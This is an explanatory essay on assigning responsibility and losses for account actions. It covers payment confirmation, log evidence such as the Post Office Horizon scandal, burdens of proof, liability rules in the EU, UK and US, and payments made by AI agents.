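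A service can limit the number of requests. In this example, stopping after three cuts the risk to 9 percent. The service can also make her type in a number shown on the login screen, which she can't see unless she started the login. A caller who claims to be from her bank can get around this by reading the number to her.

### Choosing which actions to confirm

Suppose a company's purchasing agent makes 500 payments a day and a manager needs eight seconds to read and confirm each one. Confirming them all takes about 67 minutes a day. If the requests arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, one interrupts her every 58 seconds. Confirming only the riskiest 2 percent, or 10 payments, takes 80 seconds a day.

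The manager can catch more bad payments with the shorter list even though it leaves some out. Suppose she behaves like Anthropic's testers, rejecting 17 percent of bad payments in her first 50 requests and 5 percent after that. Over 500 requests, she catches 6.2 percent. If she sees only 10, she catches 17 percent of the bad ones among them. She therefore catches more with the shorter list if it contains more than about 36 percent of all the bad payments. She could also spend a full minute on each request and finish in 10 minutes.

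Choosing the riskiest payments is only one way to reduce the work. The table compares four arrangements, assuming that 10 of the day's 500 payments are for $300 or more and that reading a line in a list takes one second.

| What the manager confirms | Time per day | A tricked agent sends $4,000 to a stranger | The agent sends it as 14 payments of about $286 | A caller persuades the manager that the payment is right |
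|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 67 minutes | She sees it among 500 requests | She sees 14 of them among 500 | She approves |
| Payments of $300 or more | 80 seconds | She sees it among about 10 | All 14 go through unseen | She approves |
| One list at the end of the day | About 8 minutes | She sees it as one line of about 500 | She sees 14 lines | She approves |
| Nothing, but she can cancel within 24 hours | None, unless she checks | It goes through unless she notices in time | They go through unless she notices in time | She lets it go through |

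Requiring confirmation only for payments above a threshold limits the size of a single unconfirmed loss, but people can avoid confirmation by keeping each payment below it. EU rules therefore cap the number or total value of low-value payments that can skip strong authentication. A £1,000 threshold would also probably cover most of the money lost to authorized fraud in Britain but miss most of the victims. Purchase scams made up about 69 percent of cases in the first half of 2026 but only £66 million of the losses, or about £690 each. The other cases averaged about £5,800.

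Some banks let customers confirm a payee once and then pay them without strong authentication. This is convenient for paying a landlord or an electricity company, but it also helps a swindler who can win the customer's trust once. UK Finance reports that investment scams often begin with small payments, which attract less suspicion and make later, larger ones harder to detect. In the European figures for 2024, about €40 of every €1 million sent by credit transfer to trusted payees was lost to fraud, compared with about €10 for credit transfers overall. Both rates are low, but the exemption clearly covers some unsafe payments.

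EU rules also let payment companies with low fraud rates skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €500 that their software scores as low-risk. Card payments exempted this way had a fraud rate of about 0.08 percent in the second half of 2024, compared with 0.091 percent for all remote card payments that year. The exemption therefore spared customers a step without an unusually high fraud rate, although authenticating the same payments might have lowered the rate further.

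When the manager approves a batch, the code must cover every line. If it covers only the total and the payees' names, software could move $4,000 from one payee's line to another's and the code would still be valid. The manager is unlikely to read all 500 lines closely, but she can compare the total with a typical day's and look at the new payees. A plan is a batch of actions approved before the work starts, and Anthropic's users were much more willing to reject plans than single actions. But approving a plan is useful only if something stops the agent from departing from it.

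A delay with a right to cancel requires the least attention but gives the weakest evidence of consent. If the manager doesn't cancel, the record contains no objection, perhaps because nobody looked. A delay is most useful against mistakes and actions taken with stolen credentials, which she would recognize as soon as she saw them. It can also give a scam victim time to talk to someone other than the caller. It does less against investment and romance scams, which victims sometimes take years to recognize, according to UK Finance.

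The delay has to come before the bank sends the money, because money can leave a mule's account within 15 minutes and a right to cancel the next morning would often come too late. This is especially true of instant payments, which grew from just under 10 percent of standard euro credit transfers in early 2022 to almost 16 percent in late 2024. The number of instant payments roughly doubled over that period, while the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175 percent. By value, however, fraud grew more slowly than the payments did.

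Direct debits, in which a company collects money from a customer's account, show that a longer period for reversing payments can work. Under the main European scheme, the payer can demand a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason. This is practical because the company's bank can recover the money from the company, whereas a fraudster may already have emptied the account.

Whether a delay helps also depends on who receives the notice. If the bank sends it to the mother's registered phone, her son will read it. The bank could let her choose a second person in advance to receive a copy, but she might well choose her son.

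## Deciding who did it when an action is disputed

Suppose the retired mother notices the $4,000 timber payment eight months later and tells her bank that she never made it. The bank's log shows her registered phone and the correct PIN. To conclude that the payment was her decision, an investigator has to assume that the software recorded it correctly, that nobody could have created the entry without her phone and PIN, that she used them herself, and that nobody had told her what to do.

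The bank can examine its own systems to find out whether the software works and who else can write to the log, but it can't find out this way who was holding the phone or whose idea the payment was. The entry could therefore have come from the mother, her son, his clerk or anyone with access to the bank's systems.

The investigator also needs to know what the name in a log entry means. Post Office branches in Britain take some payments on a separate terminal called Paystation. In a statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a witness explained that each morning someone logging in to the main system accepts the previous day's Paystation transactions, and the system links the acceptance to that person's user ID. That person may not have served any of the customers.

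### What to record with each action

A dispute is usually about one action, so the service needs records of both the action and the account. The table uses the timber payment as an example.

| What to record | Timber payment | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticator used | A key on the phone, unlocked with a PIN | Presence (weakly for a PIN, strongly for a face compared with the bank's own record) | Who else knows the PIN |
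| Device | The mother's old phone | Presence, if she normally carries it | Who was holding it |
| Session | Login at 10:02 from the son's office, payment at 10:09 | Presence, by linking the payment to a login and a place | Whether someone took over an open session |
| Delegate, if any | None registered | Consent to someone else's use of the account | Whether the delegate did what she wanted |
| What the screen displayed | $4,000 and the merchant's name | Consent, by showing what the user could have known | Whether anyone read it |
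| What the user confirmed | A code tied to the amount and payee | Consent to this payment, if she was the user | Whether someone deceived or pressured her |

None of these items shows who directed the payment. For that, the investigator needs evidence from outside the log, such as the merchant's invoice, the address where the timber went and any messages between mother and son. For a payment by an AI agent, the closest equivalent is the instruction it received. Whoever runs the agent should keep a copy of that instruction, along with any email or web page the agent read that could have changed its plan.

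### The Post Office Horizon case

Sub-postmasters run local Post Office branches in Britain under contract. From 2000, they all had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system run by Fujitsu. Every four or five weeks, a sub-postmaster counted the branch's cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own figures. If the count was short, the sub-postmaster had to pay the difference or, for larger sums, ask for time to pay. Otherwise the branch could not trade in the next period. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect later testified that this was deliberate.

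The Post Office treated these accounts as proof of what sub-postmasters had done. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The previous 11 years had seen 90 convictions, so the rate rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. That jump was a reason to test the system, although a new accounting system might also have been exposing thefts that the old one missed.

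The public inquiry estimated that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The inquiry also found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. In *Judgment (No. 6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court's ruling of December 2019, Fraser (2019) accepted evidence that 22 bugs in the Horizon system had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. He found that the version used until 2010 was not remotely robust and that confidence in its successor was unjustified. The version introduced in 2017 was much better.

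Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Horizon's chief architect confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the sub-postmaster had made it. Fujitsu's witnesses accepted this only after a former employee described it.

For years, everyone in one Fujitsu support team had access that let them do almost anything to the accounts, although internal documents stated that they should not have it. Before 2009, no logs showed what they did with it. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded only when they logged on and off, and later logs were not much more useful. The experts could tell that staff had used this access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day, but not what they had done with it.

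Given the evidence about remote access, nobody could infer that a sub-postmaster had made an entry just because it was in their name. The evidence didn't prove that a Fujitsu employee had caused a given loss, because Fraser did not decide what caused the shortfall in any particular branch.

One sub-postmaster, at Lepton in Yorkshire, managed to show that an entry was wrong. In October 2012, the Post Office's management data recorded him as reversing a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He paid the money but denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. A check of Horizon's separate audit data, the only record of keystrokes, confirmed that he had not made it. Fraser observed that the error would never have emerged if he had paid without disputing the entry.

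The Post Office could have consulted the audit data in other cases, but it had to get it from Fujitsu, which charged hundreds of pounds for each request beyond an annual allowance. Sub-postmasters could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. A service that wants to rely on its logs should therefore record what its own staff do, store that record where staff can't change it, and let account holders see their entries for as long as anyone could use them against the account holder.

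A system can be right nearly all the time and still be the most likely cause of a shortfall. Suppose that in a given year bugs cause shortfalls in 1 percent of branches and sub-postmasters steal from 0.5 percent. Horizon would be correct for 99 percent of branches, but bugs would cause two thirds of those shortfalls. The Post Office's technical expert argued from Horizon's overall reliability, and its lawyer suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to suffer a loss from a bug, a comparison Fraser rejected.

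An Act of Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions in May 2024. The inquiry has published only the first of its six volumes, which covers the human impact and compensation. Its chair wrote in July 2026 that the rest was still some months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

### Digital signatures and denial

Digital signatures could have exposed the entries that Fujitsu's staff inserted. A signer keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available to anyone. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but producing it without the private key is practically impossible. If every transaction had needed a signature made with a key that only the sub-postmaster had, an entry added by Fujitsu would have failed the check.

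Digital signatures have an advantage over the one-time codes that many banks use to confirm payments. When the bank has the same secret as the customer's phone, a dishonest employee could compute a valid code. With a digital signature, the bank has only the public key, so it can check the customer's signature but not forge it. Cryptographers call this property non-repudiation, because the signer cannot plausibly claim that someone else made up the message.

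However, the mathematics shows only that the key was used, not that a particular person chose to use it. The signature would be just as valid if the clerk, or malware on the mother's phone, had produced it.

People have always been able to dispute handwritten signatures, by claiming forgery or by admitting that they signed but saying that someone deceived or threatened them. A digital signature is nearly impossible to forge without the key, but someone can still steal or borrow the key, or deceive or threaten its owner into signing. If a court treats the signature as undeniable, the owner has to prove that someone else used the key, perhaps with evidence on a phone they no longer have.

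Account lenders can exploit the same weakness. A woman who has rented out her key could report it stolen and disown everything signed after the supposed theft. If the phone's clock is the only source for the signing times, she could also disown signatures dated earlier by claiming the thief set the clock back. An independent time stamp on each signature prevents this, but she can still lie about when she lost the key.

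### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption.

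The Expert Witness Institute explains that if a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that the software was working. Prosecutors still have to prove the whole case beyond reasonable doubt, but the presumption lets them skip proving that the software was working unless the defendant can raise a doubt about it. In the Horizon cases, Fujitsu held the records that could raise that doubt. In their submission to the ministry, academics at the research project Probable Futures cite the sub-postmasters' inability to rebut the presumption as a reason to move the burden to the prosecution.

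The presumption makes more sense for simple devices. A breath-alcohol tester measures one thing, and a technician can check it against a known sample. Horizon, by contrast, handled the products of hundreds of organizations and changed constantly for two decades.

Removing the presumption entirely would also have drawbacks. If prosecutors had to call an engineer to vouch for every phone record, many straightforward trials would become slow and expensive.

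In February 2026, the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have removed the presumption that computer evidence is reliable and required prosecutors to show that it was, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Parallel Parliament records a further debate on March 10, when the presumption was still in place and the discussion had turned to changing court procedure instead. Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

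The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device only captures or records. A log entry doesn't fit clearly into either category. The time of a keystroke looks like something a device recorded, but the name beside it is an inference about who pressed the key, generated by software. If courts treated the whole entry as a recording, the reform would not cover the name, which is the part that misled them about the sub-postmasters.

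### Burdens of proof in payment disputes

Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, when a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical breakdown affected it. A record that the customer's card or phone was used is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment or acted fraudulently. If the bank alleges fraud or gross negligence by the customer, it must provide supporting evidence.

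Britain adopted the same rule in 2017. A British bank therefore has to prove that its computer worked before it can refuse a customer a £400 refund, while a prosecutor seeking a prison sentence can generally start by presuming that the computer worked. Because the rule includes the word "necessarily", a court can still find for the bank if the log is detailed and the customer's story doesn't fit it.

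The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires the bank to show that a consumer authorized a disputed transfer. But the act generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer use the account. If the mother's bank can prove that she gave her son the phone and PIN, it may not have to prove that she knew about the timber.

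Business accounts get less protection. Under the commercial code that US states have adopted, a bank and its business customer can agree on a security procedure. If it is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order that passes it can bind the customer even if nobody at the company authorized the order. To avoid being bound, the company has to prove that the order came from neither someone it had trusted with its payments nor someone who got access through the company. If the son had used his firm's own account, he might have had to prove where a thief got the PIN.

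### Internet subscribers and copyright

US courts have considered a similar question about internet connections. A film company traced illegal sharing of *The Cobbler* to an internet address in Portland, Oregon. It sent 400 notices and got no reply, then obtained records from the internet provider Comcast that named Thomas Gonzales as the subscriber (Project DISCO, *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales Provides Additional Clarity on Contributory Infringement*, 2018). The connection served an adult care home, where residents and visitors could use it (DWW, *US Court of Appeals rules copyright owners need more than an IP*).

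In August 2018, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Cobbler Nevada's lawsuit against Gonzales. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzales* (2018), the court held that it could not reasonably infer that Gonzales was the infringer solely because he was the registered subscriber, since several people and devices may share a connection. Being the subscriber also wasn't enough to make him liable for other people's infringement. The company had to pay $17,000 toward his legal fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Adam Sandler Movie Entity Owes Legal Fees for Copyright Claim* (2018).

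The ruling concerned what a plaintiff must allege to start a case, so a film company with more evidence against a subscriber could still proceed. But that evidence is hard to get. *How Do You Know It Was Me*, a case comment in *Cardozo Law Review*, points out that plaintiffs aren't entitled to use the court's powers to gather evidence until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. A bank is in a better position because it already has logs and can ask its customer questions.

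The ruling is also only loosely relevant to verified accounts. Anyone within range of a care home's wireless network may be able to use it, but a bank login requires a particular phone and PIN, so a login is stronger evidence against the account holder.

### Blaming the innocent or excusing lenders

An investigator can make two kinds of mistake: blaming a holder who had no part in the action, or excusing one who lent the account. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a probability p that the holder lent it. Let B be the harm of blaming an innocent holder and E the harm of excusing a lender. Blaming the holder does less harm on average when

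p > B / (B + E)

If blaming an innocent person is as harmful as clearing a guilty one, the threshold for blame is a 50 percent probability of guilt, which matches the usual standard in civil cases. If blaming an innocent person is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90 percent. Criminal courts demand more certainty than civil ones for the same reason.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short. Imagine 1,000 disputed payments, 700 of them disputed by innocent holders and 300 by holders who lent their accounts to someone else. The right phone and PIN appear in the log for 30 percent of the innocent holders, because of theft and trickery, and for 90 percent of the lenders. If the bank must also produce evidence such as messages or a delivery address, suppose it can do so against 2 percent of the innocent holders and half of the lenders.

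| Rule | Innocent holders blamed | Lenders excused |
|---|---|---|
| The log entry is enough | 210 of 700 | 30 of 300 |
| The bank needs further evidence | 14 of 700 | 150 of 300 |
| The bank needs further evidence and has better records | 14 of 700 | 60 of 300 |

Requiring further evidence spares 196 innocent holders from blame but excuses 120 more lenders, so the stricter rule is better unless excusing one lender does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as blaming one innocent holder. Better records help more than either rule alone. In the last row, better records let the bank prove its case against 80 percent of the lenders without blaming any more innocent holders.

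The service decides how good its records are, which is a strong argument for giving it the burden of proof. A bank gains little by paying for better records if it can win every dispute with a bare log entry. Losing when the evidence is thin would give it a reason to record who had access and what the screen displayed.

A fair procedure can still require the account holder to provide information. An investigator could require the mother to name everyone with access to her phone, since she knows this and the bank doesn't, while leaving the bank to prove the rest. An honest answer would lead the investigator to the son, and a false one would provide a specific statement to check against the phone's location and the timber merchant's delivery records.

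## Deciding who bears the loss

Even with good records, some investigations never establish who decided on an action. The retired mother's bank may never learn whether she or her son decided on the $4,000 timber payment, but one of them, or the bank, still has to bear the loss. Liability law can settle this without identifying the controller. It assigns the loss to someone easy to find, such as the account holder or the bank, and leaves that party to pursue whoever decided on the payment.

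Most of the laws in this area resemble one of four simple rules:

- The holder pays for everything done through the account.
- The holder pays if she was careless.
- The holder pays if she gave someone access.
- The service pays.

Whoever pays for a loss has a reason to prevent it. Suppose a bank could add a check that costs $3 per account each year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10,000 loss from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. The check would prevent an average of $5 in losses per account each year, so it is worth its cost. A bank that bears the losses will add it, but a bank that can pass them all on to its customers has little reason to.

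Making the holder pay for every loss gives her a strong reason to guard her PIN, but she can't fix the bank's software. The carelessness rule requires only reasonable precautions from her and leaves the bank with the remaining risk, though the two may argue about what was reasonable. The access rule discourages her from lending her account, but not from taping her PIN to her phone. If the bank always pays, it has a strong reason to improve its checks, but the holder has less reason to refuse when someone asks to borrow her account.

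The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for putting the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a lent account, that is usually the holder, who can refuse to lend it. For a stolen login, it may be the service. But stolen and lent logins can look the same in the service's records, so a law that treats them differently needs evidence that the service may not have.

### Business accounts in the United States

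Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which sets the rule on agreed security procedures for business accounts, comes closer than any other US payment law to making the account holder bear every loss. Under the Arizona Legislature's version, *Authorized and verified payment orders*, a payment order binds the customer "whether or not authorized" if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

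In 2009 thieves used the login details of Patco Construction, a builder in Maine, to send about $589,000 from its account. The bank blocked or recovered about $243,000. Its software had flagged the transfers as unusually risky, but nobody was reviewing the flags. The bank also asked security questions for every transfer above $1, which gave malware on Patco's computers many chances to record the answers. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable.

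In 2010 thieves sent $440,000 from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, to Cyprus. The company had declined its bank's offer of a procedure that required two employees to approve each transfer. In 2014 another appeals court left the company with the loss. Article 4A therefore gives banks a reason to offer good security and businesses a reason to accept it. The rule works less well for a firm with only one employee.

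### Careless holders in the European Union

Under current EU law, a bank generally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card or login. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she failed, deliberately or through gross negligence, to protect her login details.

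The EU is replacing these rules with a regulation. The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April keeps the €50 limit and describes gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness." Its example is keeping login details beside a card, where other people can easily read them. Under the text, courts should also consider how new and complex the fraud was, whether the customer had fallen for the same trick before, and whether the bank gave her a specific warning. Because countries interpret gross negligence very differently, the text encourages the European Banking Authority to issue guidelines.

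A customer who deliberately hands over her PIN may be worse off than one who is careless. European rules require her to take all reasonable steps to keep her login details safe, and if she deliberately fails to, she bears all the losses from an unauthorized payment. If she agreed to the payment, it isn't unauthorized, so she can't claim a refund on that ground. The European carelessness rule therefore works much like an access rule when someone lends an account.

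Two provisions move the whole loss back to the bank unless the customer acted fraudulently. The first applies if the bank failed to require strong authentication or used an exemption from it. The second applies if the bank had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud but didn't suspend the payment. The second provision gives banks a financial reason to act on warning signs from monitoring. But an unusual payment isn't enough by itself to justify suspicion, so a pensioner's first payment to a timber merchant probably wouldn't qualify.

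The regulation would also require a bank to refund a consumer tricked by someone impersonating that bank, provided she promptly told the bank and reported the fraud to the police. The bank could refuse if it proved fraud or gross negligence on her part. The provision would not cover a consumer tricked by a caller claiming to be a police officer, even if she made the same payment.

None of this is law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0, and that Parliament has yet to hold its second reading. Ecovis expects the regulation to apply about 21 months after publication, which would be autumn 2028 at the earliest (*RegRally Insights*, 2026).

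### American consumers who hand over access

In the United States, Regulation E limits what a consumer can lose from an unauthorized electronic transfer. If someone steals her card and she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, she pays at most $50. If she waits longer, the limit is $500. No limit applies to later transfers that she could have prevented by reporting an unauthorized one within 60 days of receiving her statement. According to eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the bank can hold her liable only if it gave her the required disclosures.

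Under the official interpretation of the rule, a bank can't use a consumer's negligence, such as writing her PIN on her card, to raise these liability limits.

The rule is different when a consumer gives someone her card, because the exception in the eCFR applies to anyone she furnished with an "access device." According to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, that means "a card, code, or other means of access," so the exception also covers a shared PIN.

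SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* gives the example of a friend who offers to fetch a missing ingredient for dinner and adds a few things for themselves. Suppose the cardholder hands over her card for $8 worth of cream and the friend spends $300. Under the official interpretation, she is liable for the full $300 because she gave the friend access, even though the friend spent more than she allowed. If a thief had found the card with the PIN written on it and spent $300, she would owe at most $50, provided she reported it promptly.

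This makes the rule hard on families. A mother who needs help with her bills may face a larger loss than one who leaves her PIN lying around. She can limit future losses by telling the bank to stop accepting her son's transfers, but she may not know she needs to until the money is gone.

A deceived consumer has more legal protection if someone else operates the account. If a caller tricks her into revealing her PIN and then makes a transfer, the transfer is unauthorized under the official interpretation of Regulation E, because the caller got access by fraud. If the caller instead persuades her to enter the transfer herself, the caller still controls the account, but Regulation E generally doesn't protect her, because its definition of an unauthorized transfer requires someone else to have initiated it.

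### Refunds for authorized fraud in Britain

Since October 7, 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most consumers who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the firm may deduct up to £100. It can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself. The scheme doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes about goods and services.

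The sending and receiving firms each pay half. This change is important for lent accounts because the receiving firm, which often verified the money mule and opened the account, now has to pay even if it never learns who controlled the account. However, each firm gets only half the benefit of its own precautions. The $3 check that prevents $5 in losses would save the firm only $2.50, so the firm might decide against it.

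Most eligible victims have recovered their money. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that by March 31, 2026, firms had returned £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost in eligible claims. They had rejected 3 percent of claims for lack of care. But about 137,000 of the 438,300 claims were outside the scheme. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, used a broader measure that included many ineligible losses. By that measure, the refund rate rose from 54 to 65 percent, but individual firms ranged from 21 to 94 percent.

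Frontier Economics also found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21 percent lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Firms' costs for prevention and administration rose by £44 million to £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

That benefit could disappear if criminals switched to scams the scheme doesn't cover. Losses to international scams, which it excludes, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the scheme caused all of that increase, and if scams that victims had not yet reported fell as much as the others, its net effect would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics considers its estimates conservative because fraud would probably have grown without the scheme.

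It is also hard to tell how much of the fall the scheme caused, because it applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by no more than 23 percent. This may be because firms with the most to lose did the most, but firms with unusually high rates in one year also tend to move closer to the average in the next. In interviews, many payment firms said the scheme had motivated or accelerated their precautions, which is some further evidence that it had an effect.

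UK Finance's figures look less encouraging because claims for authorized fraud rose in 2025. But UK Finance counts cases when firms close them, while Frontier Economics counts scams when they happen, so some of the increase may come from old investment scams. The evaluation covers only the first year, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

Frontier Economics found no evidence that refunds make customers careless, which is one objection to them. Firms rejected only 0.5 percent of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam. However, only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the scheme. People can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of, so we can infer little from this evidence about what would happen if everyone knew.

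### Two German decisions about eBay accounts

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has twice considered whether an eBay account holder is liable when someone else uses the account. The outcomes differ because one case concerned an infringement of a company's rights and the other a contract.

| | 2009 decision | 2011 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the account | The holder's wife, without his knowledge, according to him | The holder's future husband, without her knowledge, according to her |
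| What happened | She advertised a necklace as "Cartier Art" | He offered catering equipment from €1, then withdrew the offer |
| Who sued | Cartier, for infringement | A bidder who had offered €1,000 and valued the equipment at €33,820 |
| Result | The holder is answerable for an infringement as if he had acted himself, because he hadn't secured his login | The holder isn't bound by the contract, even if she hadn't secured her login |

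In 2009 the court reasoned that login details identify who is acting on eBay, so someone who leaves them unsecured makes it unclear who is behind a listing and must accept being treated as the person responsible. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the listing had infringed Cartier's rights.

In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that failing to protect a password does not by itself bind an eBay account holder to a contract someone else makes through the account. The holder must have authorized the other person, approved the deal afterwards, or created an appearance of authority on which the bidder could rely. One unauthorized listing did not create that appearance. eBay's terms made members responsible for all activity on their accounts, but the bidder couldn't use those terms against the holder because they were an agreement between eBay and each member.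 The same reasoning could limit how far an AI company's terms help a stranger harmed by an agent.

Under these decisions, if the son sold counterfeit drills through his mother's unsecured eBay account, the drill maker could pursue her. If he bought timber through the account once without her knowledge, the seller probably couldn't pursue her. But if she knew he was using it to buy timber every month and did nothing, a court could find that she had tolerated his acting for her, and the contracts might then bind her.

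### Naming the driver

Vehicle law deals with a similar problem, because a license plate identifies the registered keeper rather than the driver. In England and Wales, a private parking company can recover an unpaid charge from the keeper if it doesn't know who was driving. The keeper doesn't have to pay if they give the driver's name and a usable address, or if the car was stolen.

A similar rule for accounts would make the holder pay unless she named the operator. She usually knows who has her phone, so the rule would put the burden on the person with the information. It would also give her a reason to keep track of who uses her account. Germany, by contrast, doesn't fine a car's keeper for speeding without evidence of who was driving, but when it can't identify the driver, it can order the keeper to log future journeys. A bank could similarly require a customer to register her helpers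 after one unresolved dispute.

Liability is harder to assign for accounts than for cars. A car has one driver, but naming the clerk who typed in a payment doesn't identify the son who ordered it. The owner of a stolen car no longer has it, while the holder of a stolen password still does, so someone who lent out her account can more easily claim it was stolen. Someone who rented her account to a stranger online may be able to give only a username. The requirement to give a usable address means a username wouldn't clear her, but it would also make a deceived holder liable if she couldn't identify the person who tricked her, unless the law made an exception for fraud. A mistake is also more serious when the disputed amount is $10,000 instead of a parking charge.

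### Contracts made by AI agents

Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, the main US model law on electronic contracts. It lets software agents form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognizes such contracts, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound."

The UN's trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. For example, a shop that receives an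 order for 1,000 kettles from a pensioner's automated agent might not be able to insist on payment.

These rules bring the attribution problem back. If the son runs an agent through his mother's account, he is the person using the system, but the shop sees only her name. To hold him to the contract, the shop would need evidence that he ran the agent.

Courts and legislatures have generally refused to let people blame the software. In 2020 Singapore's highest court upheld trades that algorithms had made at about 250 times the market price, because the programmer who wrote the algorithm that profited had neither known of a mistake nor tried to exploit one. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. A California law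 in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not settle how to divide the loss among them.

### User, developer or platform

Payment law is unclear about who bears the loss when an AI agent spends too much. If the mother gives an agent her PIN, her bank might argue that she furnished an access device, as if she had lent it to a friend. But Regulation E refers to "a person," and it is unclear whether that includes the software or the company that runs it. In Britain, Freshfields (2026), a law firm, found no guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. It suggests regulators might borrow from their approach to authorized fraud.

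Pinsent Masons, another law firm, asks first whether the user authorized the agent at all, and then whether each payment stayed within the limits. Suppose she gives an agent a £100 budget. If it spends £140, it has exceeded its authority, and the company that deployed it may have to take some responsibility. If it spends £95 on something useless, it was authorized and stayed within the budget, and she may have to bear the loss.

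Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes the hardest cases as those where the agent follows its permissions but produces a result the user didn't reasonably expect. The agent might pay a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update, or choose a fraudulent merchant because of manipulated content online. The British government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for agents. Linklaters' *Agentic payments* also raises the questions of what rights users should have to undo a payment and how to protect the merchant if they do.

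The user could be made to pay because she chooses the task, sets the limits and benefits from the work. But she can't inspect the model or repair its mistakes. The developer can fix a fault for all its customers at once, and paying for losses would give it a reason to do so. However, if it charges $20 a month, one $10,000 loss uses up a month's revenue from 500 subscribers. It may respond by raising prices or refusing to let agents make payments. The bank or shopping platform can stop a suspicious payment before it goes through, but it may not know what the user asked for.

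Ashfords argues that making users bear the risk of every permitted payment would make agents hard to trust, while making providers bear the risk of every surprise could make agents uneconomic. It also warns that each company in the chain may describe itself in its contracts as a mere technical intermediary, leaving nobody responsible. As a practical compromise, the user could bear losses within limits she clearly set, and whichever company failed to enforce those limits could bear losses beyond them. But both payments of the duplicate invoice may be within the limit. The developer seems the better choice to bear that loss, since the user could have prevented the error only by checking the agent's work herself.

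From December 9, 2026, new EU product liability rules will treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

Platforms may also have to pay when they host the advertisement or message that started a scam. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the EU's planned payment regulation would make online platforms reimburse banks if they had been told about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This would hold platforms liable for carelessness, but it may do little about a scam that ends before anyone reports it.

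The technology industry group CCIA Europe objects that the deal favors banks and telecom companies and makes it easier for criminals to keep exploiting consumers, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new Payment Services Regulation*. The group's members would have to pay, so its opposition is unsurprising. Some people Frontier Economics consulted about the British scheme complained, conversely, that it puts the pressure on payment firms when much of the fraud starts on platforms and phone networks. Britain's PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms criminals use to reach victims. This should help show how much of the loss platforms could prevent.

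### A $10,000 loss under the four rules

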